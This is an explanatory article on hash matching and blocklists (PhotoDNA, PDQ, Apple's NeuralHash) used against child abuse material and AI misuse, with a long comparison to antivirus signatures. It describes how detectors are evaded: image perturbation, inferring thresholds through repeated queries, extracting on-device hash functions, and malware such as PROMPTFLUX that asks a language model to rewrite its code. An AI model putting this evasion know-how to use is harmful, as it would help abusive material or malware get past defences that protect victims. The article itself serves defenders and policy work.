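# Known-bad lists and hash matching as defences against AI misuse, and how they are evaded

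## What a known-bad list is and how a match is judged

A known-bad list, or blocklist, records things that somebody has already identified as harmful. Each entry is a *signature*, a stored pattern that identifies one known item or a narrow family of items. The list may hold codes computed from abusive photographs, the addresses of websites that host them, or words that hardly anyone types into an image generator for an innocent reason. A service using the list blocks anything that matches an entry and allows everything else.

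The method is older than generative AI. Virus scanners have long matched files against lists, and in 2009 Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, a program that recognises known images of child sexual abuse. AI companies now use lists to clean their training data, check what users upload and refuse certain prompts. OpenAI (2025) counts both hash matching and blocklists among its guardrails. The main alternative is a *classifier*, a model trained to sort items into categories, including items nobody has seen before. Matching against a list can only show whether an item, or something very close to it, is already on record.

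### The four steps

When a user uploads a picture, the software computes a signature from the file, usually a short code called a *hash*, and compares it with the hashes on the list. It then applies a *threshold*, the distance or score at which a comparison counts as a match, and the service acts on the result.

The UK's communications regulator sets out the matching rule formally in Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). Let *H* be the function that turns an item *s* into a string of bits, *D* the set of hashes on the list, and *d* a distance between two hashes that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. The item matches if *D* contains some hash *h′* for which

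*d*(*H*(*s*), *h′*) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the threshold. Say the hashes are 64 bits long and the distance is the share of positions at which two of them differ. An upload that differs from a listed hash in 5 positions is then 5/64, or about 0.08, away from it. With *ε* at 0.10 the service has a match. With *ε* at 0.05 the same picture goes through.

Exact matching sets *ε* to zero. It normally uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. Two files with the same hash are therefore almost certainly identical, but a picture saved again at slightly lower quality no longer matches. Approximate matching uses a *perceptual hash*, which is computed from how an image looks, so that similar images get similar codes.

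"Similar" here applies to the whole image, not to what it depicts. In Ofcom's example, near-identical photographs of two different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. For the same reason, a new photograph of a known victim will not usually match the old ones.

What a service does with a match depends on how far it trusts the list and the matcher. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which deal with intimate images shared without consent, distinguish verified hashes from unverified ones. A hash is verified if someone had confirmed that the original content was abusive when the hash was added to the database. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the provider should review the content. After that, it may take down matching content automatically if it has enough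 confidence in the technology. The provider should repeat this process if it changes the configuration of a perceptual matcher, presumably because a looser threshold can match images that the earlier review didn't cover.

### Where an AI service can put the check

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers who build products on the company's models, advises those whose products handle pictures or video to consider perceptual hash matching against known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This requires matching software, such as PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list to match against, which sometimes come from different suppliers. The guide points to lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and to a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit. For text, OpenAI suggests blocking keywords and web addresses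 associated with CSAM. The rest of its advice covers measures that don't use lists, including classifiers for uncatalogued material, human review, reports to the authorities and rate limits.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who uploaded abusive images to ChatGPT and asked for detailed descriptions of them. The company matches uploads against images flagged by its own child-safety team and against the vetted library of Thorn, a US non-profit that makes detection software. It also runs Thorn's classifier to find images that are on neither list. When it finds abusive images, it reports the user to NCMEC and closes the account.

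The check can be run much earlier, on the training data. A model trained on abusive images is more likely to be able to produce them, according to a 2024 report on synthetic content from NIST, the US standards institute. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of captioned images from the web, contained real CSAM even though its developers had tried to filter it out. The video-generation company Runway screens its training data with a combination of hash matching, classifiers and language-model moderation, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

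Lists are less useful for checking a model's outputs. A newly generated image is ordinarily not on any list, and NIST discusses output filtering in terms of classifiers. Thorn (2025) does market hash matching for outputs, as well as for inputs and training data. A match on an output would suggest that the model had reproduced a known image or barely changed it. Lists become more useful once a reviewer has confirmed that a generated image is abusive, because its hash can then go into a shared database and other platforms can block copies.

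A hosting platform could also check model files by comparing each uploaded model with identifiers of models built to generate abuse. In 2024, NIST still listed shared databases of such identifiers among the things that needed developing.

### Misses and false matches

In this invented example, a service checks 10,000 uploaded images. Of these, 100 are copies of images on its list, some cropped or compressed. Another 50 are abusive images that nobody has listed, and the remaining 9,850 are harmless. Abuse is more common here than on most real services, which makes the result look better than it would in practice.

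| Upload | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a listed image | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Abusive image, never listed | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless image | 30 | 9,820 | 9,850 |
| All uploads | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

The 30 harmless images the matcher flagged are *false positives*, and the 60 abusive images it missed are *false negatives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, which here is 90 out of 120, or 75%.

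Engineers weigh precision against *recall*, the share of the items worth catching that the matcher caught. Recall depends on which items are counted. For copies of listed images, it is 90 out of 100, but for all abusive images it is 90 out of 150, or 60%. Anyone reading that a matcher "catches 90%" needs to know which images were counted. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) defines a false negative as undetected illegal content that the technology "was intended to detect under its current configuration". Under that definition, the 50 unlisted images probably don't count as false negatives, though they are still on the service.

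The 10 and the 50 also need different remedies. The 10 were altered copies of items on the list. According to Ofcom, perceptual hashes cope well with everyday changes such as a new file format, mild compression or a small added logo. They do worse against *evasion*, which means changing an item so that it no longer matches but keeps its harmful content or function. By 2022, researchers with access to the hash function had produced images that looked unchanged to a person but no longer matched. Ofcom cautioned then that these were laboratory results, with little evidence on how well they would carry over to working systems. A better hash function or a looser threshold can recover some altered copies.

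Neither will do much for the 50, because nothing on the list is close to them. Only a new entry or a different kind of detector helps. Network security has the same problem. *Network Traffic Signature Analysis*, from the catalogue of computer defences kept by the US research organisation MITRE, separates misses due to disguised content from misses due to "zero-day" attacks, which are too new to have a signature. Lists therefore need constant additions. According to IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, the organisation added 317,101 new images and videos to its hash list in that year alone.

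The 30 false positives are a separate matter because they affect people who have done nothing wrong. Some false matches are accidents of the hash function. Ofcom reproduces two unmanipulated photographs that look nothing alike but have the same hash under Apple's NeuralHash function. Other false matches occur because the list contains an entry that should not be there. The matcher then works correctly but still flags an innocent upload, and adjusting the threshold will not fix the error. Outsiders can seldom check for such entries, since possessing the original images may be a crime.

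Under Ofcom's draft code, providers should take reasonable steps to get wrong entries removed from the list. When matched content turns out to be harmless, the provider can conclude from a cryptographic match that the entry is wrong. It can conclude the same from a perceptual match only if the two hashes are identical, because otherwise the approximate comparison may have wrongly matched the content to a correct entry.

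A wrongly flagged user can lose a post, lose income or have their access to the service restricted. Under a policy like OpenAI's for CSAM, they could have their account closed and be reported to NCMEC if no reviewer caught the error.

Raising *ε* in the example would catch some of the 10 altered copies that were missed, but it would also add to the 30 innocent files wrongly flagged. Ofcom knows of no perceptual hash function that avoids both errors, so it leaves the setting to each provider, within limits. It says providers should consider how common the abuse is on their service, what proportion of their flags are wrong and how reliably they catch those mistakes. They should also record how they struck the balance and review it at least every six months.

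### What an attacker can learn

How easily someone can evade a detector depends heavily on what they know about it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) defines a *white-box* attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may have query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Many attacks fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case, so a high success rate with white-box access does not show that an ordinary user could do the same.

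The operator of a hash matcher has reason to hide its hash function, distance measure, threshold and list. Many of the published attacks that Ofcom reviewed in 2022 needed a copy of the function, or knowledge of at least one listed hash or the image behind it, so keeping these details secret blocks many attacks. But secrecy also excludes people who might have found the function's natural errors, and it leaves the public to trust the operator about what is on the list. Ofcom calls this trade-off a conundrum and does not resolve it.

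Someone who can repeatedly choose inputs and watch the results may also be able to infer hidden settings, and a numerical score reveals more than "blocked" or "allowed". This is one reason to limit queries. OpenAI advises developers to use rate limits and to attach a stable identifier to each end user, which helps them trace a series of attempts to one person even when each attempt looks unremarkable.

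Where the matcher runs matters just as much. If it runs on a company's server, outsiders see only its replies, and the operator can often recognise an attack from their attempts and respond. A matcher on a user's own phone or computer has to include the hash function and sometimes part of the list. Researchers have shown that attackers can extract these from the software, so they are no longer limited to black-box access. Similarly, NIST notes that image generators people download and run themselves may lack prompt filters, and that users can bypass any filters they do have more easily than those on a hosted service.

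### The case for lists

Lists remain attractive despite these gaps, partly because they cost little to run. A hash is much shorter than its source file and faster to search, and the service need not keep any of the original material. Small companies can also start cheaply, because the Tech Coalition, an industry body, has a free programme through which eligible firms can obtain a PhotoDNA sublicence.

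A match is also easier to explain than a classifier's score, because it points to a specific entry and the list's maintainer can say how that entry got there. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies.

The strongest argument for known-bad lists is that abusive material circulates repeatedly. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. In 2025, companies reported 29.4 million images, of which only 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which only 28% were unique. These figures do not directly measure the share that a list would catch, because a unique file may already be on a list, and companies that search with lists will report a lot of listed material. But they do show that a single verified entry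 can save much work, including for NCMEC's staff, who use hash matching to avoid viewing the same abuse again.

Adoption of hash matching is patchy. At the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, while just over 300 companies had sent it reports during the year, though some of those that don't receive its hashes may use other lists. The British regulator Ofcom has started to push for wider use. In its *Statement* (2026) in May, it concluded that the evidence suggests hash matching is effective against intimate image abuse, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place. In November it followed with stronger rules on CSAM in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). These rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services (IWF, *Ofcom tightens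 rules on child sexual abuse imagery*).

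## What virus scanners showed about matching known files

Antivirus companies have used known-bad lists for decades against opponents who make money by getting past them. Their early lists failed in many of the ways AI companies now have to think about, but the antivirus companies kept the lists and added other defences behind them.

### How a scanner matches a file

The simplest signature is a cryptographic hash of the whole file, so only an exact copy matches. The scanner hashes each new file and looks up the result, which takes almost no time even with millions of entries.

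A *byte pattern* is a sequence of bytes that analysts have found in a piece of malware and don't expect to find in ordinary software. The scanner searches for this sequence inside the file, so it can still find a match if the rest of the file changes. Fred Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) gave an early example, a replacement for the command that starts programs, which refuses to run any file containing a marker left by one particular virus. Cohen pointed out that an attacker who knew about the check could use a different marker.

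Rules combine several patterns with conditions. For example, a rule might flag any Windows program under one megabyte that contains at least two of three listed phrases. Many analysts write such rules in a language called YARA. One rule can cover a family of related programs, including variants nobody has seen yet, but rules have to be kept up to date. Google released YARA rules for 6 newly tracked malware families and revised its rules for 10 older ones in a single week, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic General Availability (GA), now accessible from Private Scanning reports* (2026).

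Antivirus companies write signatures from malware samples, which they collect from customers' machines, from decoy computers set up to attract attacks, and from services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file and see which of dozens of scanners flag it. An analyst or an automated system then picks out a pattern to use as the signature. Before releasing it, the company tests it against a large collection of clean files, because a false positive on a common file can do more harm than the malware would have. In April 2010, a McAfee update identified a core Windows file as a virus and disabled many computers running Windows XP. Signature updates once arrived on disk every few weeks, but scanners now download them throughout the day or query the company's servers about a file as the user opens it.

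### Cohen's proof

All these signatures describe something already found. Cohen asked whether a program could detect viruses without signatures, by examining any other program and determining whether it was a virus. No program can do this without error in every case, a result that reached a wider audience through Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987).

By a virus Cohen meant a program that infects other programs, altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified copy. As *Virus Detection is an Undecidable Problem* (2024) notes, the definition concerns infection and ignores whatever else the program does to its host. The proof then goes by contradiction:

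1. Suppose there is a procedure *D* that can examine any program. It always finishes, and it returns "true" if the program is a virus and "false" if it is not.
2. Somebody could then write a program *C* that contains *D* and runs it on *C* itself.
3. The author gives *C* one instruction: infect other programs if *D* returns "false", and otherwise leave them alone.
4. If *D* returns "true", *C* infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and *D* was wrong.
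5. If *D* returns "false", *C* infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and *D* was wrong again.

*D* has to return one answer or the other, so it must be wrong about *C*. The argument doesn't depend on how *D* works, so a more sophisticated *D* would fail too.

Cohen used a similar construction to show that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. If one existed, two variants of a virus could each run it on the pair, then behave differently if it found them equivalent and identically if it didn't, so its answer would be wrong either way. Signatures for malware families are meant to recognise variants, and this result means that no general test can do so perfectly.

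Watching what a program does has the same problem as reading its code. Cohen's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus, though there is nothing wrong with it. A monitor would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate copying, and Cohen argued that this raises the original question again.

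The proof rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it leaves open the possibility of catching nearly all viruses with some mistakes. Cohen said explicitly that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. A scanner that flagged every program would miss no viruses, but it would be useless. *C* is also a contrived program, and the proof contains no estimate of how often real malware is this hard to classify. Cohen suggested accepting false positives and some misses in order to catch a large number of viruses. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) similarly treats the impossibility as a reason to redefine the problem and look for what works in practice. One such redefinition is to run only approved programs, which avoids having to judge unknown ones.

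The argument does undermine any hope of a permanent defence. Although any particular virus can be caught, an attacker can write a new one to evade any particular detector. Cohen correctly expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

### Malware that changes its form

Cohen had also described a virus that inserted irrelevant statements into each new copy of itself, and noted that the number of possible variations was very large. Later malware writers developed this idea in two main ways. *Polymorphic* malware encrypts its main body differently in each copy, leaving only a small decryption routine readable. *Metamorphic* malware rewrites its own instructions, so that each copy does the same job with different code. Other attackers used malware that did not change itself, and had their servers produce a new version for each download. In all these cases, the hash of one copy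 cannot be used to recognise the next.

Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 99% of malware hashes "are only seen for 58 seconds or ...", according to Palo Alto Networks, a security company that supplied data for it. The figure is ten years old, so it isn't a current measurement. It also counts hashes rather than attacks, and the two numbers can differ widely. The data Palo Alto Networks supplied covered more than 38 million network sessions carrying 2.7 million distinct samples, an average of about 14 sessions per sample. If most samples appeared only a few times, as the report concluded, a minority must have appeared very often. A hash list would be quite useful against that minority but nearly worthless against the short-lived majority.

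### The pyramid of pain

Some clues are much harder for an attacker to change than a hash. In a 2013 blog post, the security researcher David Bianco ranked kinds of clue by how much trouble an attacker faces once defenders start detecting them. He called the ranking the *pyramid of pain*. Hash values are at the bottom, though according to the security company SOCRadar, Bianco added them only in 2014. The levels above are, in ascending order, IP addresses, domain names, traces that an attack leaves on a network or computer, the attacker's tools, and the attacker's habitual methods (tactics, techniques and procedures).

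At the bottom level, Cisco explains, a file with a known malicious hash is simple to detect and just as simple to replace. Switching to a new IP address takes attackers a little more work, and switching to a new domain takes more still. A gang that always gets in by phoning staff and persuading them to reset passwords would have to learn a different way to break in if defenders could detect that method.

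*A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from Sqrrl, where Bianco then worked, notes that defenders can obtain hashes and IP addresses and load them into security tools fairly easily, whereas methods are harder to identify and apply. This largely explains why people keep using hash lists that attackers can evade so easily.

The pyramid's ordering is based on experience, and it doesn't quantify the effort an attacker needs at each level. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a project that builds on the pyramid with a method for designing detections that are harder to evade, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released in 2023. The effort needed can also change over time. Tools rank near the top because writing a new one used to take skill and weeks of work, which is less true now that a language model can write a serviceable script in a minute.

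### What scanners added

Antivirus companies responded with checks that don't need an exact copy. A *fuzzy hash*, roughly the equivalent for files of a perceptual hash for pictures, can catch a lightly edited version. It fails against malware that re-encrypts its whole body, because that changes almost every byte. *Emulation* is meant to catch such malware. The scanner briefly runs the suspect program in a simulated computer, lets it decrypt itself and then searches the simulated memory for known byte patterns. A *sandbox* is a more elaborate version, an isolated machine on which the program can run for longer.

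Behaviour monitoring runs on the user's real computer. A program that suddenly encrypts hundreds of documents looks like ransomware regardless of its code. But the monitor can stop the program only after it has started encrypting. Some backup software also encrypts documents in bulk, so Cohen's compiler problem applies here too, in a milder form.

Reputation systems record how many computers have a file, how long it has been in circulation and who signed it. Attackers who constantly change their malware give every copy a new hash, but this also makes each copy rare, which reputation systems treat as suspicious. A small developer's latest release can look suspicious too, because few computers have it yet. Faster updates also helped, by shortening the time between the first sighting of a file and its arrival on everyone's list.

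Signatures stayed in use as the first layer. They take little enough computation to run on every file, they work before the file runs, and a well-tested one seldom flags innocent software. A match also identifies the malware, which helps the people cleaning up. And because old malware keeps circulating, signatures still catch files that the slower layers would otherwise have to examine.

### Malware that uses language models

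So far, the evidence does not show that language models have made signatures useless, even though they can rewrite a program in many more ways than a fixed scrambling routine can.

The clearest attempt is PROMPTFLUX, a program for installing other malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described. It requests new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model, probably to avoid signature matching, and one variant was meant to rewrite itself completely every hour. But the self-updating function was switched off in the samples Google examined. Google judged that the program was still in development or testing, found that it could not yet compromise a victim's device, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Google's analysis gives no detection rates for the rewritten versions, so PROMPTFLUX is better evidence of what its developer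 intended than of whether such rewriting evades detection.

HONESTCUE, another experiment, is sometimes grouped with it. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explained that HONESTCUE gets code from Gemini for its second stage, which downloads and runs further malware, but does not rewrite itself. Google's May report describes it as self-modifying, but the February analysis is much more detailed. The second stage runs in memory and leaves no payload file on the disk for a scanner to hash. Google suspected that HONESTCUE was a proof of concept by a single developer or small group, partly because one account had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, possibly to see whether antivirus products recognised them. In June, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reported on academic researchers' prototype of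 a worm that learns as it spreads.

The malware that Google found in real attacks used models in other ways. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine in 2025, got the commands it ran from a language model hosted online. A signature can't match commands that aren't in the file, but the program itself did not change between runs. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, also used against Ukrainian organisations, contain harmless filler code that a model wrote in advance to hide the malicious part, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and comments in CANFAIL's code point out which blocks are unused. Oddities like these could well serve as signatures.

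Attackers can also have a model write a tool once and use it as it is. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June case that the security company Huntress investigated, in which an intruder used an AI-written script to map a victim's network. Traditional signatures are little use against a script that exists nowhere else. But the attacker also logged in with stolen credentials and took data out through legitimate cloud tools, both methods that defenders already monitor. In Bianco's terms, the attacker had replaced a tool with little effort but kept the same procedures.

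McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, tried to measure how much AI-enabled malware reaches real victims. McBroom's team at Palo Alto Networks collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12, about 3%, on computers running the company's endpoint protection. The company says it blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, using the same sandboxes and behaviour monitoring it uses on conventional malware. This is encouraging, but the company sells those defences and sees mainly its own customers, and the collection would not include malware that nobody noticed. The 405 samples also include programs that merely impersonate AI brands, so the study is not a test of self-rewriting code.

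In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's latest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks made up of several AI agents. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one such framework had been used against real targets. These frameworks mostly affect the speed of an intrusion, and a faster intrusion leaves less time for anyone to add a new signature, even if the files involved never rewrite themselves.

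### How far the comparison carries

However an attacker rewrites malware, the new version must still run and do its job on the victim's computer, and a careless change may break it. Each time the hourly PROMPTFLUX variant was rewritten, the model had to preserve the decoy program, the access key and the self-rewriting logic. Those requirements give defenders something to look for. Malware that depends on an online model also has to contact the model's provider, which can cut it off, as Google did.

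Virus scanners made up for the failure of file hashes with emulation and behaviour monitoring, but these methods have no real counterpart for images. A picture only has to look right to the person viewing it, so someone can alter every pixel slightly without breaking it, and there is no later behaviour to monitor. However, unlike variants of a virus, which can have hardly a byte in common, usable copies of a photograph must resemble each other, and a matcher can measure that resemblance directly.

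Prompts are even harder to match, since a user can completely reword or translate a request without changing its meaning. But the service can see what effect a prompt has on the model by examining the answer before the user sees it. This is about as close as an AI company gets to running a suspicious program in a sandbox.

The 58-second figure doesn't apply to images either. Malware authors change their files because they expect a scanner on the victim's machine, and with automation each change takes almost no effort. Many people who pass on abusive images don't alter the file. The repeat reports that NCMEC receives suggest that an entry on an image list can stay useful for far longer than most malware hashes did, though they don't measure how long any single hash lasts.

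## How perceptual hashes recognise a picture

An image hash stays useful for years only if it still matches a picture after ordinary edits. People save a photograph in a new format, messaging apps shrink it and websites stamp logos on it. Each of these changes the file's bytes, so a cryptographic hash no longer matches. Hany Farid, the computer scientist who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, called that kind of signature "extremely fragile" when Microsoft announced the program.

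SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns any file into 256 bits. Changing a single pixel of a picture changes about half of those bits, which is also how many differ between the hashes of two unrelated files. The number of differing bits therefore doesn't show how similar two files are. PDQ, a perceptual hash function from Facebook (now Meta), also produces 256 bits. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested it on images from Australian police investigations and found that converting a picture to another file format usually left every bit unchanged.

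### From picture to match

Perceptual hash functions vary widely, but most follow a sequence of steps that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

The software first standardises the image, usually by converting it to greyscale and shrinking it to a small fixed size, so that a large original and a small copy become nearly the same grid of pixels. This removes colour and fine detail, which later steps cannot recover.

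The software then extracts features, meaning quantities that describe the picture's layout and change little when someone compresses or brightens it. Some functions divide the image into squares and measure each one, according to Ofcom, while others break it down into waves of light and dark or pass it through a neural network. The software encodes the features as bits or small whole numbers, which form the hash.

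The service then measures the distance between the new hash and those on the list, and applies the threshold. It hashes each upload only once but may have to compare it with millions of entries, so it needs a fast comparison as well as a good hash.

### A hash with nine bits

The simplest perceptual hash is the *average hash*. Real versions shrink the picture to 8 by 8 pixels and produce 64 bits, but a 3 by 3 grid is enough to show the method. Each cell in the grid shows its brightness, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), followed by the bit it produces.

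| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200 → 1 | 180 → 1 | 60 → 0 |
| Middle | 190 → 1 | 115 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| Bottom | 170 → 1 | 80 → 0 | 40 → 0 |

The mean brightness is 120.6. Cells brighter than the mean get a 1 and the rest get a 0, so the code, row by row, is 110 100 100.

If someone brightens the picture by adding 20 to every cell, the mean also rises by 20, to 140.6. Every cell stays on the same side of the mean, so the code doesn't change.

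Compression changes the cells less evenly. If it lifts the middle cell from 115 to 125 and leaves the others alone, the mean rises only to 121.7. The middle cell is now brighter than the mean, so the code becomes 110 110 100. One of the nine bits has flipped, because that cell was already close to the mean. The top left cell, at 200, would have needed a far bigger change. Resizing can have the same effect, since each cell then averages slightly different pixels. A matcher will catch this copy only if it allows codes to differ by at least one bit.

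### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

PhotoDNA's developers targeted only images that someone had already identified. Farid recalls that finding every form of child sexual abuse material was not technically feasible, but they could disrupt the circulation of known images, which victims had described as a lifelong harm. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel recount that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid agreed on four requirements in 2008. The technology had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one in 50 billion, correctly identify at least 99% of abusive images (presumably known ones), and avoid extracting or sharing any identifiable content. The error rates that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured on photographs of faces were far higher than both accuracy targets allowed.

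Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together a probable outline from public information. In this outline, the software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it calculates four numbers, which measure how strongly the brightness rises and falls across and down the square. The resulting 144 numbers each run from 0 to 255 and take up 8 bits, for a total of 1,152 bits. Because the numbers measure changes in brightness, adding the same amount to every pixel should not change them unless some pixels reach the maximum.

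Anyone can inspect and run PDQ, whereas PhotoDNA users have to sign a licence. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), Facebook built PDQ from scratch but drew heavily on an older function called pHash. Both functions use the *discrete cosine transform*, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves represent large areas of light and dark, and narrow ones represent fine detail. Compression mostly disturbs the fine detail, so pHash keeps the broad waves.

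PDQ reduces the picture to a 16 by 16 grid of wave strengths and turns each strength into one bit of a 256-bit hash, which is 1 if the strength is above the median and 0 otherwise. Half the bits in an ordinary hash are therefore 1, and a change that turns one bit on must turn another off. Dalins and colleagues observed that PDQ distances are nearly always even numbers for this reason. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score. A low score means the service should not rely on the hash, because a picture with very little structure, such as a photograph of a blank wall, could easily match another blank picture.

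NeuralHash, which Apple introduced in 2021, gets its features from a neural network and produces a hash of only 96 bits. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that the network was trained on pairs of images, some showing an original and a modified version that people would consider the same, and others showing two pictures that people would consider different. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Fixed planes divide this space, and each bit of the hash records which side of one plane the point is on. Similar pictures should land close together and so on the same side of most planes.

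Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a colour photograph and a black-and-white version of it that have the same NeuralHash. Engineers chose the features used by PhotoDNA and PDQ by hand, so they can say roughly which pictures will get similar hashes. This is probably harder to do for a trained network like NeuralHash.

### Measuring the distance

For strings of bits, the usual measure is the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. In the toy example, 110 100 100 and 110 110 100 have a Hamming distance of 1. Dividing by the length, 9, gives about 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1 in Ofcom's formula. PDQ's developers regard a distance of 30 or less out of 256 as a confident match, while two hashes picked at random would differ in 128 places on average.

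The Hamming distance works badly for PhotoDNA, whose hash is a list of numbers. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so two nearly identical measurements can differ in all eight bits. Researchers instead compare the numbers themselves, using one of two distances. For hashes *x* and *y*, with *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* as their *i*-th numbers:

*L*₁(*x*, *y*) = Σ |*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|

*L*₂(*x*, *y*) = √( Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² )

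The L1 distance adds up the differences. The L2, or Euclidean, distance squares them, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the total. Suppose the four numbers for one square are 10, 0, 40 and 5 in the original and 13, 4, 40 and 5 in a copy. The differences are 3 and 4, so L1 is 7 and L2 is 5. If only one number had changed, by 7, both distances would be 7. L2 therefore gives more weight to one large change than to several small ones with the same total.

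Microsoft has not disclosed which distance or threshold it uses for PhotoDNA, so outside researchers have to choose their own. Calculating the L2 distance across a long list also takes a fair amount of computation. In *Efficient Hash Lookup for PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) converted the 144 numbers to 300 bits that can be compared by Hamming distance, and reported no loss of accuracy.

### Why tolerance lets in false matches

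A nine-bit code has 512 possible values. For each entry on the list, a matcher accepts one of these values if it requires an exact match, 10 if it tolerates one different bit, and 46 if it tolerates two. If the codes of unrelated pictures were spread evenly over the 512 values, the chance that one of them matched a given entry would be about 0.2%, 2% and 9% respectively. A longer list raises the chance of a false match. With a tolerance of one bit, twenty entries whose accepted codes don't overlap would cover 200 of the 512 values.

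Choosing the threshold more carefully does not solve the problem. Suppose an unrelated photograph is bright in the same five cells as the compressed copy. Its code is also 110 110 100, one bit away from the original's. Any threshold that accepts the copy also accepts the unrelated photograph, because the matcher compares only the codes.

Unrelated pictures of the same kind are more likely to have similar PDQ hashes than chance alone would suggest, because their layouts are similar. Dalins and colleagues give the example of passport photographs, which all show a head and shoulders against a flat background. If each of the 256 bits were set by a fair coin toss, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would almost never differ in 30 or fewer bits.

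Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found this pattern in NeuralHash. Across 30,000 images without people, each of the 96 bits was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, as one would expect if the bits were random. Across 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, 30 bits fell outside that range. Some bits also tended to change together. A hash like this distinguishes fewer pictures than its length suggests, and it does worst on faces, which are common in both abusive images and family albums.

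### How much of the picture a hash reveals

One remedy is a longer hash, since more bits can separate more pictures. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that a longer hash necessarily contains more information about the image. Someone could learn from the toy code only that the picture is bright on the left and at the top centre. PhotoDNA's 144 numbers describe the edges in 36 parts of the picture, so someone could learn much more from them.

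Researchers disagree about how much of a picture can be recovered from its hash in practice. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) describes reconstructing rough likenesses of faces from several kinds of hash. PhotoDNA's hashes, the longest, seemed to reveal the most. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports partial reconstructions only from PhotoDNA hashes, and the faces in them were not recognisable.

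Some of the disagreement may come from the reconstruction models. Steinebach asks whether the rebuilt images come more from the hash or from the model's training pictures. A model trained only on portraits will presumably produce a portrait, whatever the hash contains. That makes the most striking results somewhat less alarming, but both studies recovered something from PhotoDNA hashes, so publishing such hashes would be unwise. Ofcom adds that a hash of personal data may also count as personal data, which would give organisations legal duties about how they store and share it.

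### Apple's proposal

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to look for known CSAM among photos that users were uploading to iCloud, its online storage service. The matching would happen on the user's device.

Each phone or computer would hold an unreadable version of a hash list from NCMEC and other child-safety organisations. Before uploading a photograph, the device would compute its hash and compare that hash with the list using *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that finds the items two parties have in common without exposing the rest. The device would not learn the result, so users couldn't test pictures to find out what was on the list. The device would send Apple the photograph with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result, the hash and a derivative version of the image.

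Apple could read the vouchers only if an account reached a threshold number of matches. It planned to enforce this by splitting the secret needed to read them into shares. In Apple's example, any ten shares out of a thousand are enough to reconstruct a secret, but nine reveal nothing. Apple engineers later put the threshold at around 30 matches, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. Once an account reached it, Apple's staff would have reviewed the matches and, if they were genuine, disabled the account and reported the user to NCMEC.

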